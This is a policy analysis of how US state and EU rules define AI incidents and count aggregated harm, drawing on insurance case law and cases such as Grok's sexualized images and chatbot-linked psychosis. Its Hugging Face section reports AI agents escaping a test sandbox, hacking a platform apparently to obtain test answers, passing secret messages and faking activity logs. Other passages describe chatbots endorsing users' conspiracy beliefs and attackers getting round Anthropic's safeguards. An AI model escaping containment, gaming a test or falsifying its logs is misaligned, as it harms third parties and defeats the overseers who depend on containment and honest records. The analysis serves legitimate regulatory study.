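Gomez and colleagues call 6,700 an hour the peak, but it was the rate over one sampled day, and longer counts imply higher averages. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, or about 8,300 an hour. It also reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualized images of all kinds. The group used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images and applied the result to the 4.6 million that Grok had made. These totals may include images that Oh would not have counted.

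Grok generated the 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 9, according to OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary. The entry also reports that 23,000 of them probably showed minors. If that figure comes from the same sample as the 3 million, it is based on about 100 images, so the true number could be considerably higher or lower. The summary calls all 3 million images non-consensual, but a count of sexualized images cannot show whether the people in them consented.

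According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X first restricted image editing to paying users, then blocked altered images of real people in revealing clothing worldwide. On January 19, Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) still described government intervention in the United States as limited. Regulators elsewhere acted without needing to meet a catastrophe threshold, so some law still covered the images despite the gap in SB 53.

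### Signs of psychosis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimates that around 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". It estimates that around 0.15% show explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and around 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users appear in more than one group.

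Gomez and colleagues give 0.07% as the combined share for psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI applies that figure only to psychosis and mania, and the combined share for all three must be at least 0.15%.

OpenAI's post does not convert these percentages into numbers of people. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently given a figure of 800 million weekly users. From that figure, The Decoder calculates in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* that about 560,000 people a week could show signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million could show signs of suicidal thinking.

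None of these people has been diagnosed through ChatGPT, and OpenAI warns that its system has to tolerate some false alarms to find rare cases. With 800 million users, a system that wrongly flagged one healthy person in 2,000 would produce 400,000 false alarms a week. The percentages also don't establish the cause, because some people in any large population are psychotic or suicidal, and some of them use ChatGPT.

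OpenAI can measure its own model's replies more directly. It scored two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. The earlier version behaved as OpenAI wanted in 27% of cases and the updated one in 92%. OpenAI chose conversations that models tend to fail on, so the earlier version would have done much better in ordinary use. The result still suggests that some people in crisis had been getting poor replies, but it doesn't show how many were harmed by them.

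### Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for a broader kind of harm in consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. The paper defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their own values. An example of acting against one's own values is a user who sends a breakup message that Claude wrote and afterwards says "it wasn't me".

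One AI model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of risk. In a test, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. That standard is loose for a four-level scale, since a moderate case rated severe would still meet it.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
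|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted such a distortion or acted on it | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action they regretted | 0.018% |
| Signs of severe vulnerability in the user | About 1 in 300 |

The 0.048% is about 720 of the 1.5 million conversations, and the researchers think it is probably a lower bound because they could detect harm only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. In one group of about 50 cases, users came to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most went on believing. A reporting system that depends on complaints would miss these cases. Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment at a higher rate than to other conversations.

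Moderate or severe potential increased between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply after May 2025. The data come from conversations on which users chose to give feedback, and Sharma and colleagues are unsure what caused the increase. For instance, the kind of person who gives feedback may have changed.

Sharma and colleagues could not follow a user from one conversation to the next, because privacy rules limited them to single transcripts. They expect small distortions to compound over time, but their method would miss this. Their 0.076% is not comparable to OpenAI's 0.07%, because the first is a share of conversations, the second is a share of weekly users, and they measure different things.

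### Why the severity scale failed

Grouping the incidents should have made them severe enough to escalate at the fifth question. That question uses a scale from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks. Reviewers separately score ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and human rights. Gomez and colleagues write that both cases reached level 3 in several categories but did not reach level 4 in any.

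They give several reasons. The numbers that define level 4 describe tangible outcomes, but the main harms here were humiliation, distress and emotional dependence. The scale also has no way to combine categories, so an incident that scores level 3 for privacy, human rights and toxic content gets an overall score of level 3, the same as one that scores 3 for privacy alone. And because reviewers cannot raise a score for vulnerable victims, sexual images of children rate no higher than those of adults.

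Gomez and colleagues are inconsistent about the scores, however. In their summary of results, they put the psychological harm at level 4, citing deaths and hospital stays. They put the Grok images at level 3 in the summary but at level 4 or 5 in total in the discussion. If the same team can reach different scores for the same case, other reviewers probably would too.

The team escalated both cases because the harm had crossed borders. The evidence for this was strong for Grok, given the twelve jurisdictions. It was weaker for the psychological harm, because OpenAI did not break its figures down by country and most confirmed cases came from American reports. The team inferred that this harm was international from the worldwide use of chatbots.

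That reasoning would apply every week to any chatbot used worldwide. Governments would have to treat the harm as a permanent emergency or ignore it, so Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal increases instead.

### Both cases under SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, while people were making the Grok images. The images came from Aurora, a separate image generator that xAI paired with Grok. The law therefore applies only if Aurora is a frontier model or if Grok counts as the model involved, and neither is certain. The table assumes that the law applies.

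| Part of the definition | Grok images | Psychological harm |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of harm | Mostly privacy and dignity, which do not count | Some deaths and hospital stays, but no reliable total |
| Counting rule | Millions of separate requests from uncoordinated users | No event to count |
| Listed conduct | None | None |
| Causal link | Clear, since the model made the images | Disputed, and often impossible to settle for one person |
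| Within "catastrophic risk"? | No | No |

Neither case involves the listed conduct, whichever counting rule is used. Users asked for each Grok image, and the listed crimes don't include making a sexual image of someone or telling a frightened user that a conspiracy against them is real. Neither Grok nor ChatGPT escaped its developer's control, since both were giving users what they asked for or seemed to want.

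A clause that added up a year's harm would therefore cover Model B, whose thefts are on the list, but not two of the best-documented real cases.

If California deleted the list of conduct as well, the Grok images would probably still fall short, because the law measures harm in deaths, serious injuries and property. The psychological harm might qualify. Suppose ChatGPT materially contributed to the death or serious injury of one in 11,000 of the 560,000 people who may show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That would be 51 people, enough to pass the threshold. But someone would have to establish that the conversations contributed, which OpenAI's figures do not show.

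Neither case is clearly a critical safety incident either. The cases involved no stolen weights, and no model deceived its developer. The item on loss of control fits poorly, because a chatbot that flatters a deluded user is still under its developer's control in the ordinary sense.

### Both cases under the EU definition

The EU's definition of a serious incident isn't limited to listed types of conduct, so one chatbot user's suicide or severe breakdown could qualify. The Code of Practice also requires less proof of causation. Gomez and colleagues read it to mean that a company may report a death when it only suspects a causal link, and other harms when the link is reasonably likely.

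The company has the conversation but would still have to learn of the death from someone such as a family member, doctor or coroner. In the British Columbia case, OpenAI's systems had flagged violent messages before the shooting, but the messages had not met the company's own threshold for calling the police. Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting must be compulsory because developers are almost alone in seeing the early signs and have the least incentive to report them.

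The category most likely to cover the Grok images is a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Photographs of identifiable people are personal data, so altering them without consent could break data protection law. xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter and would have had 15 days to report such a breach. It might have argued that there was no "incident or malfunction", because the software did what its users asked. The Commission could not have enforced the duty before August 2026.

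### Four design faults

Gomez and colleagues use the test to identify four general faults. The shorter version of their study lists all four, while the longer version lists the first three.

1. Waiting for confirmed harm. SB 53's rule on stolen weights, which applies only once someone is hurt, is an example.
2. Assessing incidents one at a time. This is how millions of Grok images become millions of minor events.
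3. Using legal terms that nobody can test quickly. The clearest case is the EU's category for breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. Under the state laws the terms are easier to test, but the numbers are high.
4. Treating a standing condition as an event. The psychological harm has no start or end date to enter on a reporting form.

Fixing the second fault alone would not have been enough in either case. Covering the Grok images would also have required a severity scale that measures humiliation, and covering the psychological harm would have required an agreed definition of what to count. OpenAI's "signs of psychosis or mania" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap, but their counts can't be added together. Gomez and colleagues therefore put shared definitions and data ahead of new triggers. They warn that without them, a rule could be complete on paper but impossible to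 apply.

### How much the test proves

Ten incidents are too few to show how often existing rules fail, and the team chose them partly to find difficult cases. It also used public reports, which over-represent sensational events and rely heavily on English-language media.

The team wrote its own criteria and included a step for grouping incidents because it already thought one was needed. The finding that a law without such a step misses grouped harm is therefore partly a result of how the team built the ten-incident test. The findings that count against the team's own design are more persuasive. The team expected its severity scale and its test for spreading harm to work, but the severity scale hardly registered psychological harm, and the test for spreading harm would keep registering it indefinitely.

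In the study, escalating an incident also means asking for an international response, which is not the purpose of SB 53. A legislature could agree that the Grok images needed such a response and still reasonably leave them out of a law about catastrophes, particularly if other laws covered them.

The evidence on chatbots is weakest on causation. Gomez and colleagues had only medium confidence that AI had caused the psychological harm, because nobody can say whether a particular person would have become ill without the chatbot. They suggest testing whether people who have a certain kind of conversation come to harm more often than similar people who do not, which would be evidence of an effect. Neither OpenAI's estimates nor Anthropic's study includes such a comparison.

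## When do many acts count as one incident?

The test of ten incidents depended on a rule that Gomez and colleagues wrote for it, which grouped cases by shared cause. A court applying the California, New York or Illinois law would have only the words "a single incident", and none of the three laws defines "incident".

The developer is the first to decide whether many acts count as one incident, when it determines which risks its framework must cover and which events to report. If California's Attorney General disagrees, he can sue for a penalty, and a judge would have to decide what an incident is. The state's Office of Emergency Services probably couldn't settle this in advance, because the only rules SB 53 expressly lets it make concern federal reporting standards that could substitute for California's.

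Judges have faced the same problem for decades in insurance cases. A policy usually limits what the insurer pays for each "occurrence" and sets a deductible, the part of each occurrence's cost that the policyholder pays. Suppose a warehouse's policy has a $1 million deductible and a $10 million limit, and burglars break in twenty times, taking $800,000 of goods each time. If the break-ins count as twenty occurrences, each loss falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If they count as one, the loss is $16 million and the insurer pays the $10 million limit.

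A single-incident clause works like the deductible, because harm counts only if one incident produces enough of it.

### Cause, effect and event

Courts count occurrences in three main ways. The cause test counts what produced the losses, the effect test counts the losses, and the event test counts events, distinguished by what happened, where and when. If a drunk driver hits three cars in ten seconds, there is one cause, one event and three effects. If he drives on and hits a fourth car an hour later in the next town, there are two events and four effects. A court may still find only one cause if it traces all four crashes back to the drinking.

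Most American courts use some version of the cause test, and a few count effects. In England the answer often depends on whether the contract says "event" or "cause". In *Axa v Field* (1996), Lord Mustill wrote that an event happens "at a particular time, at a particular place, in a particular way". He thought a cause could be something much looser, such as a continuing state of affairs. On that distinction, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users could be a cause of many losses but not an event.

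English judges and arbitrators decide whether several occurrences form one event by comparing their time, place, cause and the intentions of the people behind them. In 1970 hijackers blew up three airliners at Dawson's Field, a desert airstrip in Jordan. An arbitrator treated the explosions as one event because they happened within minutes of each other, in one place, after a single decision. The event did not include the destruction of a fourth airliner, which the same group had blown up in Cairo days earlier.

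In ordinary speech, "incident" is closer to "event" than to "cause". That favors a developer who wants many small harms counted separately, but the American cases show that courts can depart far from ordinary usage.

### Two planes at the World Trade Center

Larry Silverstein's company leased the World Trade Center in July 2001 and insured it for about $3.55 billion per occurrence. On September 11, planes hit the two towers about sixteen minutes apart. The insurers owed at most about $3.55 billion if the attack was one occurrence, but up to about $7.1 billion if it was two.

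The insurers had not all agreed to the same wording, because most had signed only preliminary documents when the towers fell. One form defined an occurrence as all losses attributable to "one cause or to one series of similar causes". In 2003 a federal appeals court held that the attack was plainly one occurrence under this definition, since both crashes came from a single coordinated plan. Another form did not define "occurrence", and the court said a jury would have to decide what it meant there.

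In 2004, one jury found that most of the World Trade Center's insurers had agreed to a form whose definition made the September 11 attack one occurrence. A second jury found that the attack was two occurrences for nine other insurers. Together the verdicts raised the maximum payout to about $4.6 billion, and the insurers eventually paid about $4.55 billion.

The state AI laws, like the form without a definition, do not define a single incident. If two unsupervised cyberattacks sixteen minutes apart each destroyed $600 million of equipment, reasonable people could disagree about whether the $1.2 billion in damage came from a single incident.

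### One pandemic, counted two ways

In January 2021 the UK Supreme Court interpreted business-interruption policies that paid out if a disease occurred near the insured premises. According to Insurance Insider's *Guy Carp*, the court treated each case of Covid-19 as a separate occurrence, so by that count the pandemic in Britain was millions of occurrences.

Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance, against years with unusually large losses. Covéa had insured children's nurseries that the government ordered to close in March 2020, and it claimed the cost from its reinsurer, UnipolSai. The reinsurance covered losses arising from "one catastrophe". This kind of reinsurance pays only the part of the losses above a large amount per catastrophe, so Covéa needed to add the nurseries' small individual losses together.

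In September 2024, the Court of Appeal rejected UnipolSai's arguments that the outbreak was only a state of affairs and that a catastrophe had to be sudden and violent. According to Stewarts' *Court of Appeal determines Covid-19 pandemic was a catastrophe under reinsurance contract*, the judges applied the requirements of time and place broadly and noted that the contract allowed for a flood lasting three weeks. The decision was worth £69.3 million to Covéa, according to Law360's *England and Wales Court of Appeal* (2024).

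The contract also had an "hours clause", which let Covéa count only losses that occurred within a 168-hour period as part of one catastrophe. Nurseries stayed closed for months, but the court held that each nursery's loss occurred when it closed, so the income it lost afterwards counted too. A time limit can therefore cover losses that build up over months if they all start within the set period.

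The two rulings are consistent because the courts were interpreting different contracts. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter had argued in 2021 that the Supreme Court's count didn't carry over to reinsurance, and the Court of Appeal agreed that the meaning of "occurrence" in the underlying policies was irrelevant. A test borrowed from insurance may likewise not carry over to an AI law. The count depends a good deal on purpose, and a policy meant to pay for disasters will tend to group more events into one occurrence than a policy meant to cover disease in a particular town.

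### Three states, three habits

California, New York and Illinois enacted the same words, but their courts have counted occurrences differently.

California courts look to the underlying cause. In *EOTT Energy v. Storebrand* (1996), thieves had taken diesel fuel from an insured company in 653 thefts, none large enough to exceed the policy's $100,000 deductible. A state appeals court ruled that all 653 could count as one occurrence if they belonged to a single organized scheme.

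New York courts identify the unfortunate event and consider how close together the events were in time and place. In a 1959 case, the state's highest court counted two accidents when two walls at one building site collapsed 50 minutes apart in the same rainstorm. In 2007, it considered more than 400,000 asbestos claims against General Electric. The company argued that they all came from one failure to warn. It wanted them counted as a single occurrence because its excess insurance, which sat above its basic policy, started only after one occurrence had cost $5 million. The court held that each person's exposure was a separate occurrence because the people had worked in different places, at different times, for different employers.

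Illinois courts count occurrences by cause, but they count losses separately when each results from a separate intervening human act. In *Nicor v. Associated Electric & Gas* (2006), workers had spilled mercury in 195 homes while handling old gas equipment. The Illinois Supreme Court counted 195 occurrences because each spill came from a separate human act.

Of these cases, the General Electric case is the closest to accumulating harm, and the court declined to add the claims together. *EOTT* is the closest to Model B, the imaginary agent that steals $300 at a time, and there the court allowed claims to be combined. A developer could reasonably read the same sentence more broadly in California than in New York.

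### How far the insurance cases carry over

None of these cases binds a judge interpreting an AI law. Courts usually resolve doubts in an insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it, but a statute has no equivalent party. A developer facing a penalty could ask the court to read an unclear law in its favor. The Attorney General could answer that courts read safety laws broadly to protect the public.

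The legislative history of SB 53 helps the developer more. The legislature removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the counting rule in the July 2025 text. California courts often treat deleted words as a sign that a law shouldn't be read as if it still contained them. A judge who applied the cause test from *EOTT* would come close to putting "scheme" back into the law. The Attorney General's best reply is that nobody explained the deletion, so the drafters may have thought "incident" already covered a scheme.

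The reporting form's request for "the date" of the incident also supports a narrow reading. This is weaker evidence, because a two-day attack also has no single date, yet the law would clearly cover it.

A California court would probably count one continuous operation against one target as one incident, even if it involved thousands of separate acts. It would probably not combine the acts of unconnected criminals. Operations by one actor against many victims are harder to classify.

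### AI-assisted fraud

The FBI's *Internet Crime Report* for 2025, published in April 2026, was the first to give a separate count of complaints that mentioned AI. There were about 22,000 such complaints, with losses of about $893 million out of nearly $21 billion from all internet crime. The average loss was about $40,000.

The $893 million total covers every criminal and every AI product over a whole year, and it is still $107 million short of the state threshold. The real total could be much higher, because many victims never complain or learn that the voice on the phone was synthetic. It could also be lower, since a complaint may mention AI only because the fake investment was in an AI company.

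Under the effect test, these are about 22,000 incidents. The cause test would give fewer, perhaps one for each gang, but the number would still be large because the gangs are unrelated. A lawyer could argue that all the frauds that used one model had a single earlier cause, which is that the model would write scam messages. A New York court rejected a similar argument in the General Electric case. The argument also fits the AI laws poorly, because an incident must involve a listed act by the model, and a developer's general failure to prevent scams is not on the list.

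The list of covered conduct can also exclude fraud. It includes theft by false pretense only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and in most reported frauds a person chooses the victim and collects the money. In early 2024, the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee joined a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. The fifteen transfers he made would reasonably count as one incident, but people had planned the deception. The loss was also only about one-fortieth of the $1 billion threshold.

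Human involvement may decline. In August 2026 John Lindsay of OpenAI told a California legislative hearing that criminals may use AI to automate fraud, and that newer systems can work through longer sequences of tasks with less human direction. As that happens, more fraud will come within the list, and the counting rule would become the main reason that fraud falls outside the definition, as it is for Model B.

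### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organizations. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the same hearing that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The group used ordinary, publicly available tools and needed far fewer people than such an operation once did. Anthropic reported that only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

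This was one incident under the cause test, because one group carried out one plan, but under the effect test there was one incident for each organization the group broke into. The event test is the hardest to apply. The attackers shared an intention, which was one reason for treating the explosions at Dawson's Field as one event, but they attacked separate organizations, with separate networks, at different times. A New York court would probably count each intrusion separately.

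The campaign probably did not involve listed conduct. Anthropic reported that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each operation, and those people had chosen the targets. The enacted text requires "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A person who approves the move from looking at a network to breaking into it is meaningfully supervising the model, even if the model carries out nearly all the steps. Under the July 2025 text, assisting in a cyberattack would have been enough. The item on evading control doesn't apply either, because although the group got around Anthropic's safeguards, the model was doing what its users told it to do.

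The harm is difficult to price. SB 53 counts damage to or loss of intangible property, but copying a file leaves the original in place. A stolen trade secret may lose much of its value once a rival has it, while stolen diplomatic correspondence has no market price. Even if all 30 targets had lost something, their losses would have had to average more than $33 million to pass the threshold, and most apparently lost nothing.

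SB 53 could not have applied to the campaign because the law only took effect on January 1, 2026. If the campaign happened today, California would probably not require a report, mainly because human operators were involved. Counting all 30 targets as one incident would not change that.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents built on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Mission Local (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and that 700 joined the attack.

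Every test gives nearly the same count here. One faulty test environment caused the attack, so it is one incident by cause. It is also one incident by event, because the agents shared a target and a goal and were in contact with each other, and California's lawsuit, described below, reportedly puts the attack at about two and a half days. By effect, there was one main victim. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* also mentions four accounts on four other services, which would make five victims at most. OpenAI counts those four accounts as part of the Hugging Face incident but counts accounts that its models accessed during other evaluations separately, so it effectively treats one evaluation as one incident.

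The number of agents does not affect whether their acts count as one incident. Seven hundred people who break into a building together commit many crimes, but in ordinary speech this is one break-in.

The attack on Hugging Face is also the clearest real example of listed conduct. Nobody directed the agents to carry it out, so it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The agents left an environment that OpenAI had built to contain them, which comes close to the ordinary meaning of evading a developer's control.

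The intrusion passes the test that Model B fails, but its harm was far below the threshold. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes limited monetary harm and no physical injury.

Counting becomes difficult again when other intrusions are included. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which Attorney General Rob Bonta called "only one of 80 known incidents" (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) describes the complaint as covering Hugging Face and at least 80 others. If one set of poor safety procedures caused all of them, as the state alleges, a court using a broad cause test could treat them as one long incident. Even then, 81 intrusions would have to cost more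 than $12 million each on average for the total to pass $1 billion.

### Why nobody had to report it

No one reported the Hugging Face intrusion under any state law. New York's and Illinois's laws don't take effect until January 1, 2027, so only California's could have required a report in July 2026.

Jonathan Snow, of California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, but did not say which part of the definition it failed to meet. He also said that what the state knew about the recent AI intrusions came from voluntary public disclosure. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI said that it had communicated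 with law enforcement and other authorities, though any such contact was voluntary.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm that didn't happen here. The fourth is deception of the developer, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The act's exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking ability. KQED's report that the act expressly excludes this kind of evaluation is therefore probably too broad. Arnold and Llerena found it more doubtful that the other two conditions were met. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing, and an attack with limited losses is far less severe than one that kills 51 people or destroys $1 billion of property.

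At the end of August, the research organization METR reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This evidence makes the deception condition much easier to meet than it was when Snow testified on August 10. It is still unclear whether the attack showed "materially increased catastrophic risk." There is a fair argument that it did, because hundreds of agents cooperating on an unsupervised cyberattack is close to what the legislature listed, but the state has not publicly adopted that argument.

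Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. The bill's text partly supports him, since its list of safety incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request. But such an event counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same objection.

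How acts are counted also affects California's 15-day reporting deadline. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, although the attack on Hugging Face began on July 11. Reuters also tied the company to an incident in May in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website, according to Mission Local. If everything that came from the same weakness is one incident, the 15 days might have started in May or June. If each intrusion is separate, the period for Hugging Face could not have started before July. Counting broadly may therefore reduce a company's paperwork but make its report late.

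Bonta's lawsuit doesn't depend on these definitions. It accuses OpenAI of creating a condition harmful to the public and breaking California's Unfair Competition Law, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report, *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. Sostav's Russian report, *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, says the state wants money and a court order against the practices. Under those claims, 80 small intrusions can together support a case even if none of them could trigger one under SB 53.

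### Where the count changes the result

The three real cases can be decided on the harm or the listed conduct, without counting incidents. Counting matters for Model B, because its thefts are listed conduct and their total exceeds $1 billion. Two versions of Model B differ only in who started it. In one, a single agent follows one instruction to make money and steals $300 from each of 5 million people in a year. In the other, 5,000 unconnected users each run the agent against 1,000 people.

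| Test | One agent, one instruction | 5,000 unconnected users |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | One incident of $1.5 billion | 5,000 incidents of $300,000 |
| Event | Uncertain; probably many | At least 5,000 incidents |
| Effect | 5 million incidents of $300 | 5 million incidents of $300 |

Only the upper left cell passes the threshold. The developer's duties to plan for the thefts and report them therefore depend on which test a court chooses, even though the victims and their losses don't change.

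The list of conduct in the AI laws makes the cause test more favorable to the state. In *Nicor*, an Illinois court divided one cause into 195 occurrences because a person had intervened each time. Theft counts under the AI laws only if no person meaningfully intervenes. When an agent works more independently, fewer human acts separate one theft from the next, so it is easier to treat a year of thefts as one incident.

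The claim could still fail the event test. The victims live in different places and lose their money on different days, like the people in the General Electric case. The English judges treated a three-week flood as one event, but a year of thefts is much longer. A faster agent's thefts would be more likely to count as one incident, and even a New York court might see them that way if Model B took all $1.5 billion in one weekend.

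It can also be unclear whether harms caused by copies of the same model count as one incident. An operator could give 5,000 copies the same instruction, and each could steal $300,000 without communicating with the others. The thefts would have a common cause, but the copies would lack the joint operation that made the 700 agents at Hugging Face look like one attacker. If a court treated each copy as a separate system with its own incident, the operator's choice to run many copies instead of one would take the thefts outside the definition. The developer's duties would then depend on a choice made by someone with no connection to the developer.

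## What the definitions share, and the case for and against the single-incident limit

Several definitions outside the state laws have no counting rule, so nobody applying them has to decide whether Model B's thefts are one incident or 5 million.

| Definition | Amount of harm | Counting rule | Listed conduct | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois, catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage | A single incident | Weapons help, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, evading control | Safety frameworks, risk assessments, some incident reports |
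| EU AI Act, systemic risk | "Significant impact", no number | None | None in the act; the Code specifies four risks | Assessing and reducing the risk, or withholding the model |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | One death, or serious harm to one person, property or the environment, among others | One incident or malfunction | None | A report within 2 to 15 days |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None, but the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release or during development |
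| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe scale", no number | None | Several, including weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Extra safeguards |
| Seveso III, duty to prevent accidents | Serious danger, no number | One occurrence | Uncontrolled releases, fires and explosions | Prevention policies and safety reports |
| Seveso III, notice to the European Commission | One death, one to six people in hospital, or €500,000 of damage off site, among others | One accident | The same | Notification and a later analysis |

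Only the state laws combine a high threshold, a single-incident clause and a closed list of conduct. Seveso III and the EU's serious-incident rule also count harm per event, but one death is enough to require a report. The definitions without a counting rule allow a company to add separate harms together but do not require it.

### Reasons for the limit

SB 53's drafters never publicly explained the single-incident clause. The arguments for it come mostly from people who defended the law's narrow scope or wrote about safety thresholds in general.

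The most obvious argument for the single-incident limit is legal certainty. A developer can list possible disasters and ask whether any of them could kill 51 people, whereas a running total might cross the threshold on any day without anyone noticing. When California's Department of Technology advises on which companies the act should cover, it must consider whether companies can tell that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it, according to a summary by the law firm Goodwin. It would be reasonable to want the same clarity about harms, but the clause provides less of it than one might expect, since courts have treated 653 fuel thefts as possibly one occurrence and two walls that fell 50 minutes apart as two. A rule that added up a year's thefts would give Model B's developer a clearer answer than "a single incident" does.

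The argument about causation has better support. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss the objection that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has countless effects that its developer cannot foresee and has no responsibility to prevent. They answer that regulators should specify which effects count. They think limits on developers may be especially warranted where a single event causes large-scale harm and no downstream company could be held responsible. For example, if a hospital buys a dosing program built on a frontier model and patients die one at a time, a court can hold the hospital or the program's maker responsible, but if a model running unsupervised wrecks a power grid, there may be nobody other than the developer to hold responsible.

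This is the closest thing in the literature to a principled defense of the clause, although it concerns thresholds in general and predates SB 53. The argument only half fits Model B. The thefts don't result from one large event, but there may be no intermediate company either, if users run the agent directly. The cause of one large event also isn't always easier to prove. Scientists still disagree about how the Covid-19 pandemic began, while a bank transfer to a false invoice leaves a record. The causation argument is much stronger for psychological harm, because nobody can say which users would have become ill anyway.

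Emergency agencies need events they can respond to. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argues that governments need early warning of incidents so that they can step in before a catastrophe. California's Office of Emergency Services can respond to a cyberattack on a water system, but it has no obvious response to a series of $300 thefts spread over a year.

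The $1 billion figure also has a precedent in emergency planning. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. For earthquakes, floods, hurricanes, wildfires and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, the threshold was $100 million. The state laws use the higher figure for every kind of property, so a cyberattack that did $600 million of damage to a power grid would have been a national-level event under the 2011 assessment but falls below SB 53's threshold for property damage.

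The needs of emergency agencies explain why incident reports should concern events, but not why the framework, a planning document that companies write long before any emergency, should have the same limit. New York also put its AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, takes complaints about fraud, and routinely deals with small losses spread over many customers.

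Another defense is that other laws deal with everyday harm. Goodwin describes SB 53 as a law about catastrophe "rather than more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". Two weeks after signing it, Governor Newsom signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. So the legislature was willing to count small events in a law written for them. But SB 243 covers one kind of product and one kind of harm, and neither it nor ordinary theft law requires Model B's developer to estimate the thefts before release.

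The First Amendment provides another argument for the single-incident limit. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that parts of two California laws probably violated it. One required online businesses to assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material, and the other required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A law that required developers to add up the harm done by chatbots' remarks about politics or medicine would be open to the same challenge. A company that had to keep the total low might also make its chatbot refuse lawful questions on sensitive subjects.

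This is a serious argument for the list of conduct, but it gives little support to the single-incident limit. The First Amendment doesn't protect fraudulent invoices. If California removed the limit and kept the list, developers would have to add up the harm from thefts, extortion and cyberattacks, but they would have no new reason to restrict opinions.

The last defense of the limit is the political argument that a narrow law is better than a broad one that gets vetoed. Newsom vetoed the broader SB 1047. A year later, SB 53 passed the Senate by 29 votes to 8 and the Assembly by 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The Center for AI Safety called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" but expected it to fare better than SB 1047 because it only required transparency. The Future of Privacy Forum judged that the reduced obligations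 satisfied some critics but not all.

Little evidence suggests, however, that the counting rule determined whether bills passed. SB 1047 passed the legislature with a wider rule, and New York's first definition also passed, though it had no counting rule. The controversy over SB 1047 was mainly about its duties, such as the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Companies might have fought a transparency law with an aggregation clause, but nobody has shown that they would have won.

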